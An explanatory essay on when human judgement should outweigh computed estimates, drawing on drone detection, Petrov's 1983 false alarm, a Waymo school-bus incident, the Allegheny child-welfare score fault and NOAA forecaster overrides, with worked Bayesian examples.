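Inputs can be faulty as well as out of date. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a system that combines several detectors to warn of hostile drones. Each detector reported a label and its confidence in that label, but the combining software treated high confidence in any label as evidence of a drone. When the developers played background noise to three detectors, all three returned "no drone", but the system gave a threat score of 0.68. The developers found and fixed the fault. A guard looking at an empty sky could have recognized the score as suspicious without knowing the cause, and so could an operator whose screen showed the three labels. A technical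 fault also corrupted some of the inputs to a risk score at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County.

### Software that makes the correction itself

If a known condition makes a detector less reliable, software can lower the reliability estimate without waiting for a person. In the drone design by Abraham and colleagues, one program labels the weather in the current scene and another labels features such as river and bank. The software would use these labels to estimate what share of the people present the detector can find in such conditions, at a given false-alarm rate. Abraham and colleagues built parts of this system but had not tested the whole. They also suggest asking operators what they can see of the environment, so that a person could supply the reason for a correction and the software could calculate it.

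Height is easier to account for because a drone can measure it. *Model Predictive Control For Multiple Castaway Tracking with an Autonomous Aerial Agent* (2024) labelled more than 14,000 buoys in images taken from 10 to 100 metres. It measured the share that detectors found at each height and built a function that lowers the expected chance of detection as the drone climbs. A person lowering scores by feel would be unlikely to be as consistent. But the function was built from images of buoys, and a swimmer's head is harder to see.

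*Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) compared a prediction of this kind with what a detector found in the field. On the first flight of one mission, the predicted and actual numbers rose similarly over time. On later flights the drones flew higher and the images were too coarse to identify individuals, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison in the conditions where the prediction mattered most.

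*HEROIC* (2026), a system for teams of flying and ground robots, uses geometry to find out before a mission whether a drone is any use for a particular target. If the detector can recognise the target from at most R metres away, a drone at height *a* can detect it within a circle on the ground of radius

√(R² − a²)

The drone flies no lower than 6 metres. At that height, it can recognise a target only within a circle on the ground below it. The circle's radius is 8 metres for a target that the detector recognises from 10 metres away, but only 2.5 metres for a smaller one that it recognises from 6.5 metres. If the circle is smaller than one sweep of the search pattern, the software marks the drone as "blind" to that target and changes its role. This deals with one reason an empty screen can be mistaken for searched ground, which confidence scores can't do.

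Software can also leave the scores alone and change the threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor (2026) set a driving detector's threshold separately for each kind of weather so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. The detector met this target in every weather category of one dataset, including fog, where a single threshold for all weather failed. However, these thresholds also let through 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions.

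Taylor's alternative starts from the number of false alarms, λ, that a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If the probability that a detection is real is *p*, dropping it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

A user who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every detection with at least a 0.10 probability of being correct. This rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, so Taylor uses a second model to estimate them from the detector's outputs.

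Other designs get a better picture before anyone has to decide. *Alt-UAV* (2026) limits how high a search drone climbs, because recognition gets worse with height. When the drone detects a possible person, it flies to a nearby position where its map indicates a clear line of sight. A vision-language model, which can compare an image with a written instruction, then checks the new close-up. More capable vision models will probably make better use of faint clues such as a shoe or a bit of sleeve. They still can't detect a person who leaves no trace in the image, but a change of viewpoint can bring that person into view.

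All these corrections work only if a designer anticipated the problem. A weather program can flag snow if it has a label for snow, but a person is more likely to notice if foil blankets that rescuers handed out are interfering with the detector.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet command centre near Moscow and a screen showed the word "launch". The alert came from satellites watching American missile fields, and within minutes the reported number of missiles rose to five. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, recalled in an interview 30 years later, in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that the system gave the reliability of the alert as "highest".

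That rating was a reliability estimate, so this is an unusually direct example of a person overruling one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov said, "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

According to Physics Today, Stanislav Petrov doubted the alert mainly because he expected a real American attack to be a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and the system had reported only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite technology. The strength of the alert added to his doubts, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure that was possible under the circumstances. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, though he had been instructed to base his decision on the computer readouts.

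Some of these reasons were better than others. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably start, which was relevant context that a satellite detecting rocket flames lacked. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds, at least at first, because radar could pick up missiles only well after launch, so its operators would have seen nothing in the first minutes whether or not the attack was real. None of the reasons pointed to the actual fault, which was that a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as a launch.

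Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack. If so, the correction depended on who was on duty. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the Americans had chosen to begin with a small strike.

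How much harm Petrov prevented is also uncertain. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, the alerts went automatically to the Soviet General Staff, although Petrov's job was to judge within ten minutes whether they were real. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar to confirm the attack in any case. Petrov was right to overrule the rating, but he may not have been the last safeguard.

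### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a person's answer had the opposite effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In daylight and clear weather, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The first vehicle to stop was an empty, oncoming driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

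Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had gone by, the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The agent answered a prompt from the software rather than editing a confidence score, and the car drove on after receiving the answer. The NTSB's report doesn't give the software's own confidence that this was a school bus. Still, the result was much like that of a bad override, because the car was behaving correctly until the agent, 1,000 miles away, gave the wrong answer.

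The report doesn't explain why the agent said "No", what images they had or how long they looked at them. The question may have been confusing, since "No" could mean either that this wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The passing traffic may also have misled the agent. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that other vehicles passing the bus prompted the car's question. If the agent also took the traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, asking a person added no independent evidence.

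The agent's answer may not be the whole explanation, because Waymo cars had a wider problem with school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by December 2025, when Waymo issued a recall to update its software. The defect could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, as happened on 12 January. A correct "Yes" might therefore not have kept the car in place.

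Investigators have not settled the matter. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another case in Austin on 25 March. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that the US road-safety regulator was reviewing whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The NTSB's account of the January case was still marked preliminary in September. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

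### What makes a view worth having

Neither Petrov nor the agent in Michigan was at the scene. Petrov was in a bunker thousands of miles from the missile fields, and his advantage came from other evidence and from knowing the satellites' weaknesses. A remote worker who sees only the car's camera images has the same view as the software. They may interpret the images better, but they can't see a stop arm that a truck hides from the camera. A bystander on the pavement in Austin could have answered the question by looking.

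A good vantage point helps little if the details are too small to make out. A team leader at the edge of a collapsed building may be able to see that a shape under the slab is a forearm. If the leader instead looks at a phone showing video from 100 metres up, the forearm might be three pixels wide, and the leader would be guessing from less information than the detector had.

Delay matters because scenes change. A school bus can extend its stop arms in the time it takes to send an image to another state and get an answer back. For Petrov, delay was useful because each minute without a radar detection made it less likely that an attack was under way. In both cases the person needs to know how old the information is, but a video feed that freezes without warning can look current.

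People also need time to look. Abraham and colleagues expect several drones to raise more alerts at once than one operator can review, in which case some drones would have to act on their own best estimate. An operator who looks at each alert for two seconds will probably notice less than one who studies the same picture for a minute.

Finally, the person needs to know what information the software has already used. Suppose a drone's software recognises snow and cuts a detection's score from 0.60 to 0.43. An operator who sees the snow and lowers the score further, to 0.30, has counted the snow twice. The operator is right that the detector does badly in snow, but the software has already adjusted for that.

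## When should the person's judgement outweigh the computed estimate?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. One evening the formula gives a high probability, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, even if it has predicted better than people for years. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that the model leaves out.

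Meehl returned to the example with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review of research comparing experts with formulas. They warned that experts who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct. They thought more cautious experts might do better than the formula, but few studies had tested this.

Most relevant facts that a person knows but the formula leaves out are weaker evidence than a broken leg. If the professor has a cold, for example, the estimate should fall only a little. A person who overrides an estimate therefore has to judge how strong the new fact is, and people can treat a weak fact as decisive.

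### Adding a cue to the estimate

Probability theory has a rule for combining a computed estimate with a new fact. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = system's odds × likelihood ratio of the cue

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the cue is in the two situations. If S stands for everything the system has already used, the ratio for a possible victim is

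P(cue | person there, S) / P(cue | nobody there, S)

Suppose a drone's software gives a probability of 0.20 that someone is trapped under a slab, so the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The team leader then hears knocking. Suppose that, among spots that look like this one to the camera, rescuers hear knocking at 60% of those with someone trapped and at 5% of those without, where the sound comes from loose pipes or other crews. Knocking is then 12 times as likely when someone is trapped, so the odds rise to 12 × 0.25, or 3, and the probability rises to 0.75.

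Now suppose the 0.20 came from software that had combined the drone's image with sound from a robot's microphone, which had already picked up the knocking. What the leader hears then adds much less information. Among spots where the microphone has recorded knocking, the leader might hear it at 90% of those with a person and 45% of those without. The ratio is then 2, the new odds are 0.5, and the probability is 0.33. The same sound therefore justifies a different probability depending on what evidence the software has already used.

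The rule also shows why a broken leg should change the estimate much more than a cold. Suppose the formula puts the professor's chance of going to the cinema at 0.90, which is odds of 9. If a freshly broken leg is a thousand times rarer among people who go out that night than among people who stay at home, the odds fall to 0.009 and the probability to less than 0.01. If a cold is half as common among those who go out, the probability falls only to 0.82.

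Nobody at a collapsed building has counted how often rescuers hear knocking where no one is buried, but a rough guess can be enough. Starting from 0.20, any likelihood ratio above 4 makes it more likely than not that someone is there, so a leader who is unsure whether the ratio is 5 or 30 can act the same way in either case. Even a rough guess requires the leader to consider how often the same sound would occur with nobody under the slab. The rule also assumes that the 0.20 is calibrated for cases like this one.

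### Counting the same evidence twice

A leader who used the ratio of 12 in the microphone case would report 0.75 instead of 0.33. This error is called correlation neglect, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly come from the same source. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already reflects key test results, and so counts them twice.

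In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this for yes-or-no decisions. The person and the AI each have a set of cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap simply adds the AI's evidence to their own. The table applies the model's formula to a person who is right 76% of the time alone, fully trusts the AI, and already has 90% of its cues.

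| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy of the person with the AI |
|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.0% |
| 76% | 76.6% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 59% to 65%, the team becomes slightly less accurate. The better AI uses more of the cues the person already has, so those cues count twice and the person's other cues get too little weight. The AI's few new cues don't make up for this until it is nearly as accurate as the person. In this example, the team loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy. A person who weighted the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it.

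Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from the ChatBench experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two AI models from 2024, and could change their answer. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double counting to make people less accurate than they were alone. The participants' main error was giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Participants who saw GPT-4o's responses were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

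The researchers also simulated a rule that settled disagreements using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the weaker model, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. Kong and colleagues explain that participants, unlike the rule, could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning. A person can therefore have useful information about a system's answer without knowing more about the subject than the system does.

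### When repairs outnumber new errors

The odds rule applies to one case at a time. To decide whether to allow overrides at all, a team needs to know how they turn out over many cases. If the system gives yes-or-no answers and both kinds of error cost the same, overrides help when

correction rate × system error rate > false override rate × system accuracy

The left side is the share of all cases that people repair, and the right side is the share that they spoil. Here are three versions of the calculation for 1,000 cases:

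| System error rate | Correction rate | False override rate | Errors repaired | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 |
| 10% | 60% | 8% | 60 | 72 |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 |

If a system's error rate is 10% and people catch 60% of the errors, their overrides reduce total errors only if they wrongly override less than 6.7% of the correct estimates. With a 2% error rate, that limit falls to 1.2%. A team that gets a better system therefore has to override it more selectively. This may be part of the reason Dawes, Faust and Meehl's experts found too many exceptions. When real exceptions are rare, a small tendency to see false ones is enough to add more errors than the overrides correct.

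The condition is met when override precision is above 50%, because each override of a yes-or-no answer either corrects an error or creates one. Teams can't check this when they decide. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that researchers can tell whether a person and an AI did better together only after they know the right answers. It adds that little is known about whether such an advantage lasts when the AI is updated or people learn. A rescue team would have to record its overrides and their outcomes. Field studies of experts overruling computed scores rely on such records.

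### When one kind of error is worse

In a rescue, missing a trapped person is much worse than searching an empty spot. If it is nine times as bad, Taylor's threshold rule justifies an override that starts a search when the chance of finding someone is above 10%, but one that calls off a search only when the chance that nobody is there is above 90%. The two kinds of override therefore need different limits on how often they can be wrong.

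Counting a missed victim as nine needless searches can reverse the results in the table. At the 8% false override rate, overrides did harm when all errors counted equally, with 60 repairs against 72 new errors. But if the repairs are victims the system had missed and the new errors are needless searches, the repairs are worth 540 needless searches and the new errors add only 72. At the 5% rate, overrides looked helpful, with 60 repairs against 45 new errors. But if people used them to call off searches, they would prevent 60 needless searches and abandon 45 victims, which is as bad as 405 needless searches.

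The benefit of a correct override also varies. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studies caseworkers in homelessness services in St. Louis, who can place a household in transitional housing when the usual assignment rule would send it to an emergency shelter. Places are limited, so each override leaves fewer for later households. In the study's model, most overrides bring modest gains, but a few bring very large ones, for example by averting an immediate threat to a household's safety. A caseworker who uses up the places on modest gains may have none left for an override that would bring a much larger one. These overrides change an allocation rather than a reliability estimate, but a rescue team with only a few crews faces the same problem.

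### Testing whether experts know something the model doesn't

A person can have private information and still make worse decisions than a model, so comparing their accuracy is a poor way to tell whether the person has such information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a direct test. They define private information as something outside the model's inputs that affects both the outcome and the expert's prediction. If an expert has none, their predictions should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with identical inputs.

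The test pairs patients whose recorded inputs are the same. A computer swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair with a probability of one half, then counts how many decisions would have been wrong across all pairs. It repeats this many times. If the real decisions included fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled ones, the doctors probably used information that the inputs don't contain.

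Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. To help decide whom to admit, hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which measures risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed hospital care. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1.

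The doctors nevertheless had information that the score lacked. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions within each pair would have made matters worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the other pairs it would have made no difference, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. A doctor can ask, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score.

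Even when doctors have such information, it can be unclear how to use it. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), the researchers divided the same patients into seven groups within which simple models could not usefully tell patients apart. The doctors' decisions still helped to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients. But adding those decisions to the model's predictions for everyone reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could have been due to chance.

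Consulting the doctors selectively had a larger effect. One rule let them decide for patients in a single group and made the same decision for everyone within each of the other groups. It reduced admissions from 77% to 54% among patients who didn't need hospital care, and from 99.7% to 97.4% among those who did. For every 1,000 patients, that is about 136 fewer needless admissions and 10 more people sent home who needed care. The rule is an improvement only if sending such a person home is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. Clinical guidelines set a stricter standard, under which such rules should identify at least 99% of the patients who need care.

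### Good information, poor overrides

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for cases where radiologists could improve on eight algorithms that read chest X-rays. Three radiologists and the algorithms checked 500 images for atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung, and were scored against the majority opinion of five other radiologists. Overall, the three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in 148 cases, about 30%, all eight algorithms predicted atelectasis, and each radiologist could tell to some extent which of those predictions were wrong.

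The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no additional facts about the patients. They did read the images differently from the algorithms. Alur and colleagues count this as useful expertise because none of the eight algorithms could provide it, though a better algorithm might.

The published percentages imply that the algorithms were right about 106 of the 148 patients and wrong about 42. This makes it possible to calculate what would have happened if each radiologist's answer had replaced the algorithms' answer:

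| Radiologist | Wrong answers repaired, out of 42 | Right answers spoiled, out of 106 | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Even where the radiologists' judgement was most useful, replacing the algorithms' answers with theirs would have gained almost nothing or made the results worse. Radiologist 2 corrected the most errors but also introduced the most new ones. The radiologists' readings contained information, but not enough to justify overriding the algorithms whenever the two disagreed.

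A better estimate also has no immediate benefit if it doesn't change what anyone does. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of information with a decision about whether to take an umbrella. In its example, a person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day, so it is better to take it whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Someone whose estimate rises from 60% to 90% after learning something new has a better forecast but takes the umbrella either way.

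In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object to tests like those of Alur and colleagues. They prove that the value of consulting a person is the expected loss from keeping the system's decision after hearing what the person says. If nothing the person might say would move the estimate across the threshold for a different decision, consulting them has no value, however much they know.

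Shah and colleagues measured this with five radiologists and a model that looked for five conditions in chest X-rays, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the threshold was 0.5, and the radiologists could change decisions in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the threshold rose to about 0.83, and they could do so in only seven. Even among the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, about 97% of the decisions would have stayed the same.

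This affects which cases a busy expert should review. When all errors counted equally and a radiologist had time to review 20% of cases, choosing those where the radiologist was most likely to change the decision for the better added about 16 right decisions per 100 cases. Choosing those where the radiologist was expected to improve the prediction most added 9, and choosing at random added 8. The gains were large partly because the model was weak. Reviewing half the cases added 33 right decisions per 100, so the model alone must have been wrong at least 33% of the time.

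The argument is less conclusive for a reliability estimate that software will use again, because Shah and colleagues assume a single decision with fixed options. If a leader raises a score from 0.10 to 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5, the decision doesn't change immediately, but the next piece of evidence may now be enough to push the score past the threshold. Amin and colleagues describe a similar case with a very rare disease, where neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough on its own to justify treatment. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease and each side's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. Either one raises the probability to only about 9%, but together they raise it to about 50%.

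### Adjusting the number or discarding it

Wilchek and colleagues defend replacing a computed value by arguing that experts at the scene can correct for what the system misses. That is a good reason to consider the expert's evidence, but a weaker one for discarding the system's, because a leader who knows about the slab may not know everything else that went into the computed value.

Under the squared penalty, reporting a probability of q when the right one is p adds (q − p)² to the average penalty. The table gives this extra penalty for the knocking example, in which a leader starts with the system's 0.20 and doesn't know whether the software has already used the sound.

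| What the leader reports | Software has not used the sound (right answer 0.75) | Software has used most of it (right answer 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Adjusts to 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Adjusts to 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Replaces it with 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

An overconfident 0.95 is far better than leaving the number alone if the sound is new to the system, but it is the worst choice in the table if the sound is not new. The cautious adjustment to 0.55 is never exactly right, but it does little harm in either case. Someone forced to choose between the machine's answer and their own could not make this adjustment. Ferrario and colleagues also distinguish between selecting one of two answers and combining them into an answer that neither side gave.

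The 148 chest X-rays also support adjusting the estimate. About 72% of those patients had a collapsed lung according to the majority of five radiologists. The share was 49% when Radiologist 1 answered "no" and 79% when the answer was "yes", so a "no" from this radiologist should lower the estimate to about 0.49, not to zero. Treating every answer as certain gives an average squared penalty of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.20 from ignoring the radiologist and using 0.72 for everyone. Adjusting to 0.49 or 0.79 gives 0.19. These adjustments come from the same patients used to score them, so the small improvement would probably be even smaller in new cases.

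A person is right to discard the estimate in a true broken-leg case, where the new fact is so decisive that the old number hardly affects the result. If a rescuer lifts the slab and finds nobody, it makes no difference whether the drone's estimate was 0.20 or 0.90. Discarding the estimate is also right when the person already has all of the system's evidence and can interpret it at least as well. In Kong and colleagues' model, the AI's evidence deserves some weight unless the person has every cue that the AI has. A leader who has seen the photograph the detector used might qualify, but not if the software also used an infrared image that the leader hasn't seen.

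An estimate also deserves no weight if it has nothing to do with the question, for instance because the video has frozen or the box is around a rescuer instead of the victim. The leader should then start from how often a spot like this one hides someone, rather than from a first impression, and adjust for the knocking. If that rate is 5%, the odds are about 0.053, the knocking's likelihood ratio of 12 raises them to 0.63, and the probability is 0.39. A leader who started from the frozen camera's 0.20 would get 0.75.

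To adjust the computed number, the leader has to see it first, and seeing it can sway the judgement that is supposed to correct it. The leader also has to know something about what the software used. A leader who has neither the time nor the information to work that out could report the knocking and leave the number alone, so that someone who knows what went into the estimate can combine the two.

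## Do experts correct wrong estimates in practice?

Experts do sometimes override a computed number that is wrong. The best field evidence comes from a software fault, though it involves a risk score rather than a reliability estimate. In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk score, and some of the scores shown to its workers were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to examine whether the workers' decisions followed the wrong scores, an experiment nobody could ethically have set up on purpose.

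### The faulty score in Allegheny County

When a call worker hears a report of possible abuse or neglect, the worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker has the caller's account and can look up the family's county records, which contain hundreds of items. The county's tool condenses those records into one score. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the county will later place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the child. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score across all the children and both models. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory. The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

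Because of the fault, database queries returned zero for some model inputs that should have had other values, including inputs about a family's history with the child-welfare system. A family with several earlier cases could therefore be scored as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with what the workers had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because the workers had no choice to make. That left 11,802 referrals, each of which could involve several children.

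| What the screen showed | Which referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Displayed score too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Displayed score correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory label | All | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Labelled by mistake | 57% |

If workers had relied only on the screen, they would have investigated the same share of referrals in both of the top two rows. Instead, they investigated about twice the share where the score was too low. Among referrals that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

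The results for the mandatory label are weaker. Workers declined 43% of the investigations that the software had labelled mandatory by mistake, but they also declined many that it had labelled correctly. If, for example, a quarter of these labels were mistaken, the figures in the table would mean that workers declined 31% of the correctly labelled investigations.

After the tool arrived, the workers changed which referrals they investigated. Among those that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The overall share stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many referrals as its resources allow. The workers' decisions moved towards the score in general but departed from it in many of the cases where it was wrong.

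### How far the Allegheny result goes

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with the corrected score, which is itself a forecast. A worker who investigated a family with a corrected score of 19 agreed with a properly functioning model, but the model could have been wrong about that family. Some corrected scores may also have used facts that nobody had at the time of the call, since the county's records of who was involved in a case could change as the case developed.

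The investigations partly check the hotline workers' decisions, because a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers had evidently picked out families that a colleague, after a visit, also thought needed help. This is better evidence than agreement with a model, though a decision to open a case doesn't prove that a child was in danger. The comparison also leaves out families that nobody visited.

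Workers were worse at catching overestimates than underestimates. In most score ranges, they investigated referrals with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores. They investigated them noticeably less often only in the highest range. Workers may have been reluctant to dismiss a high score when a mistake could leave a child in danger. Or an inflated score may have been harder to spot than a low score for a family with a long record.

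The workers also had access to the correct records in the county's data system, an advantage many experts lack. The fault had corrupted only the copy that went to the models. A worker who read the records and listened to the caller could reach a sensible decision without noticing that the score was wrong. The study therefore shows that decisions were resistant to the fault, but not necessarily that workers detected it. It also provides little evidence about errors in a model whose inputs are all correct.

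The workers changed decisions but never the scores, so a displayed 12 that should have been an 18 stayed on the record as a 12. Nobody at the county learned from an individual override that the database queries were failing, although a pattern of overrides might have revealed it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether the tool had widened gaps between groups. After its introduction, the share of referrals investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Among referrals that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose for both groups, slightly more for White children. That share was unrelated to the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood. They concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparities they measured. By contrast, some studies of judges have found that selective overrides widened racial gaps. These comparisons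 don't show whether workers caught wrong scores equally often for Black and White families.

### Forecasters who could change the number

Weather forecasters have had more freedom than the hotline workers. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where working forecasters try experimental software on live and archived storms. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes tests there each spring from 2014 to 2017, with six to nine forecasters each year.

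The software outlines each storm and tracks the storm across the map. The ProbSevere model combines radar, satellite and other weather data to estimate the probability that the storm will produce severe weather, and updates the estimate about every two minutes. The forecaster can accept the result or override the outline, the storm's speed and direction, the probability and the accompanying text. The probability is a forecast of an event, but by 2017 the testbed presented the forecaster's version as "forecast confidence", which makes it similar to a reliability estimate.

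Karstens and colleagues sorted the ways of working into four levels of automation:

| Level | Who controls the storm's outline | Who controls the probability and other details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software, except where the forecaster overrides it |
| 3 | Software | Software, except where the forecaster overrides it |
| 4 | Software | Software |

In 2015, forecasters worked entirely by hand (level 1) on about 60% of the forecasts that could have used automation. In 2016, they produced more than 80% at level 3. The mix was somewhat more even in 2017, though level 3 was still the most common. ProbSevere changed little over this period, so Karstens and colleagues attribute the swings mainly to the tools for taking control and giving it back.

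Some of those tools worked badly. In 2016 a forecaster could reshape an outline while the software still controlled it, but the change disappeared when the forecaster issued the forecast. The developers fixed this in 2017 by removing the editing controls from level 3. The software could also lose an outline or replace it with a new one when storms merged or split, and in 2015 forecasters often took over the whole storm just to prevent this. From 2016 the software kept the forecaster's outline on the map and let the forecaster transfer its details to the new outline.

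Forecasters were also selective about what they overrode, mostly leaving the tracking to the software and judging the likelihood themselves. At levels 2 and 3, they changed the text and the probability trend more than 80% of the time, the speed and direction 40% to 50% of the time, and the outline only 10% to 20% of the time. In 2016, when the software assumed that the probability would fall in a straight line to zero, about 5% of forecasts used the model's starting probability. The share rose to 30% in 2017, when the software began to predict how the probability would change, which was more plausible.

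### Were the forecasters' probabilities better?

The 2018 paper records how often forecasters changed the probabilities, but doesn't compare the accuracy of the new values with that of the old ones. Karstens's team reported the nearest comparison, from the 2014 tests, in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (2015). For two hail events, the forecasters' probabilities were more skilful than conventional warnings, which only declare an area to be under threat. The forecasters' low probabilities were fairly reliable, but their higher ones tended to be too high.

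In their summary of those tests, Karstens and colleagues reported that automated probabilities had the potential to be more reliable than the forecasters' and to put less area under a false alarm. The human forecasts did better on the traditional measures for checking warnings, but that advantage is hard to interpret because the 2015 paper found that those measures suit yes-or-no warnings and can penalise probabilities unfairly.

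Tornadoes were the clearest case for human control. The automated guidance in 2015 marked so many possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted the outlines and started again, and they recommended that people keep drawing them by hand. Forecasters tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones. This shows their preferences, but not whether they were more accurate on the storms they controlled.

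The forecasters also wrote discussions, which gave information that a probability can't. In 2017, six emergency managers used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as when to sound sirens. All six gave the written discussion the highest possible rating for importance, and they rated the probability lower than several other parts of the forecast.

Careful overrides take time. James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, timed forecasters working on archived storms in the 2016 tests. Each forecast or update took an average of about five minutes for a tornado and nearly three minutes for a severe thunderstorm. At that rate, a forecaster doing nothing else could revise about 20 thunderstorm forecasts an hour, but ProbSevere updates its estimate for every storm every two minutes.

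Machine learning has since made the computed probabilities harder to beat. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a spring 2022 testbed experiment in which two groups drew hourly outlooks for tornadoes, hail and wind. Both groups had the same experimental forecasting system, and one also had probabilities from machine learning. That group's outlooks were better on several measures for all three hazards, although its members were not significantly more confident. The control group had promised not to look at the web page with those probabilities but could have opened it, and doing so would tend to shrink the difference between the groups.

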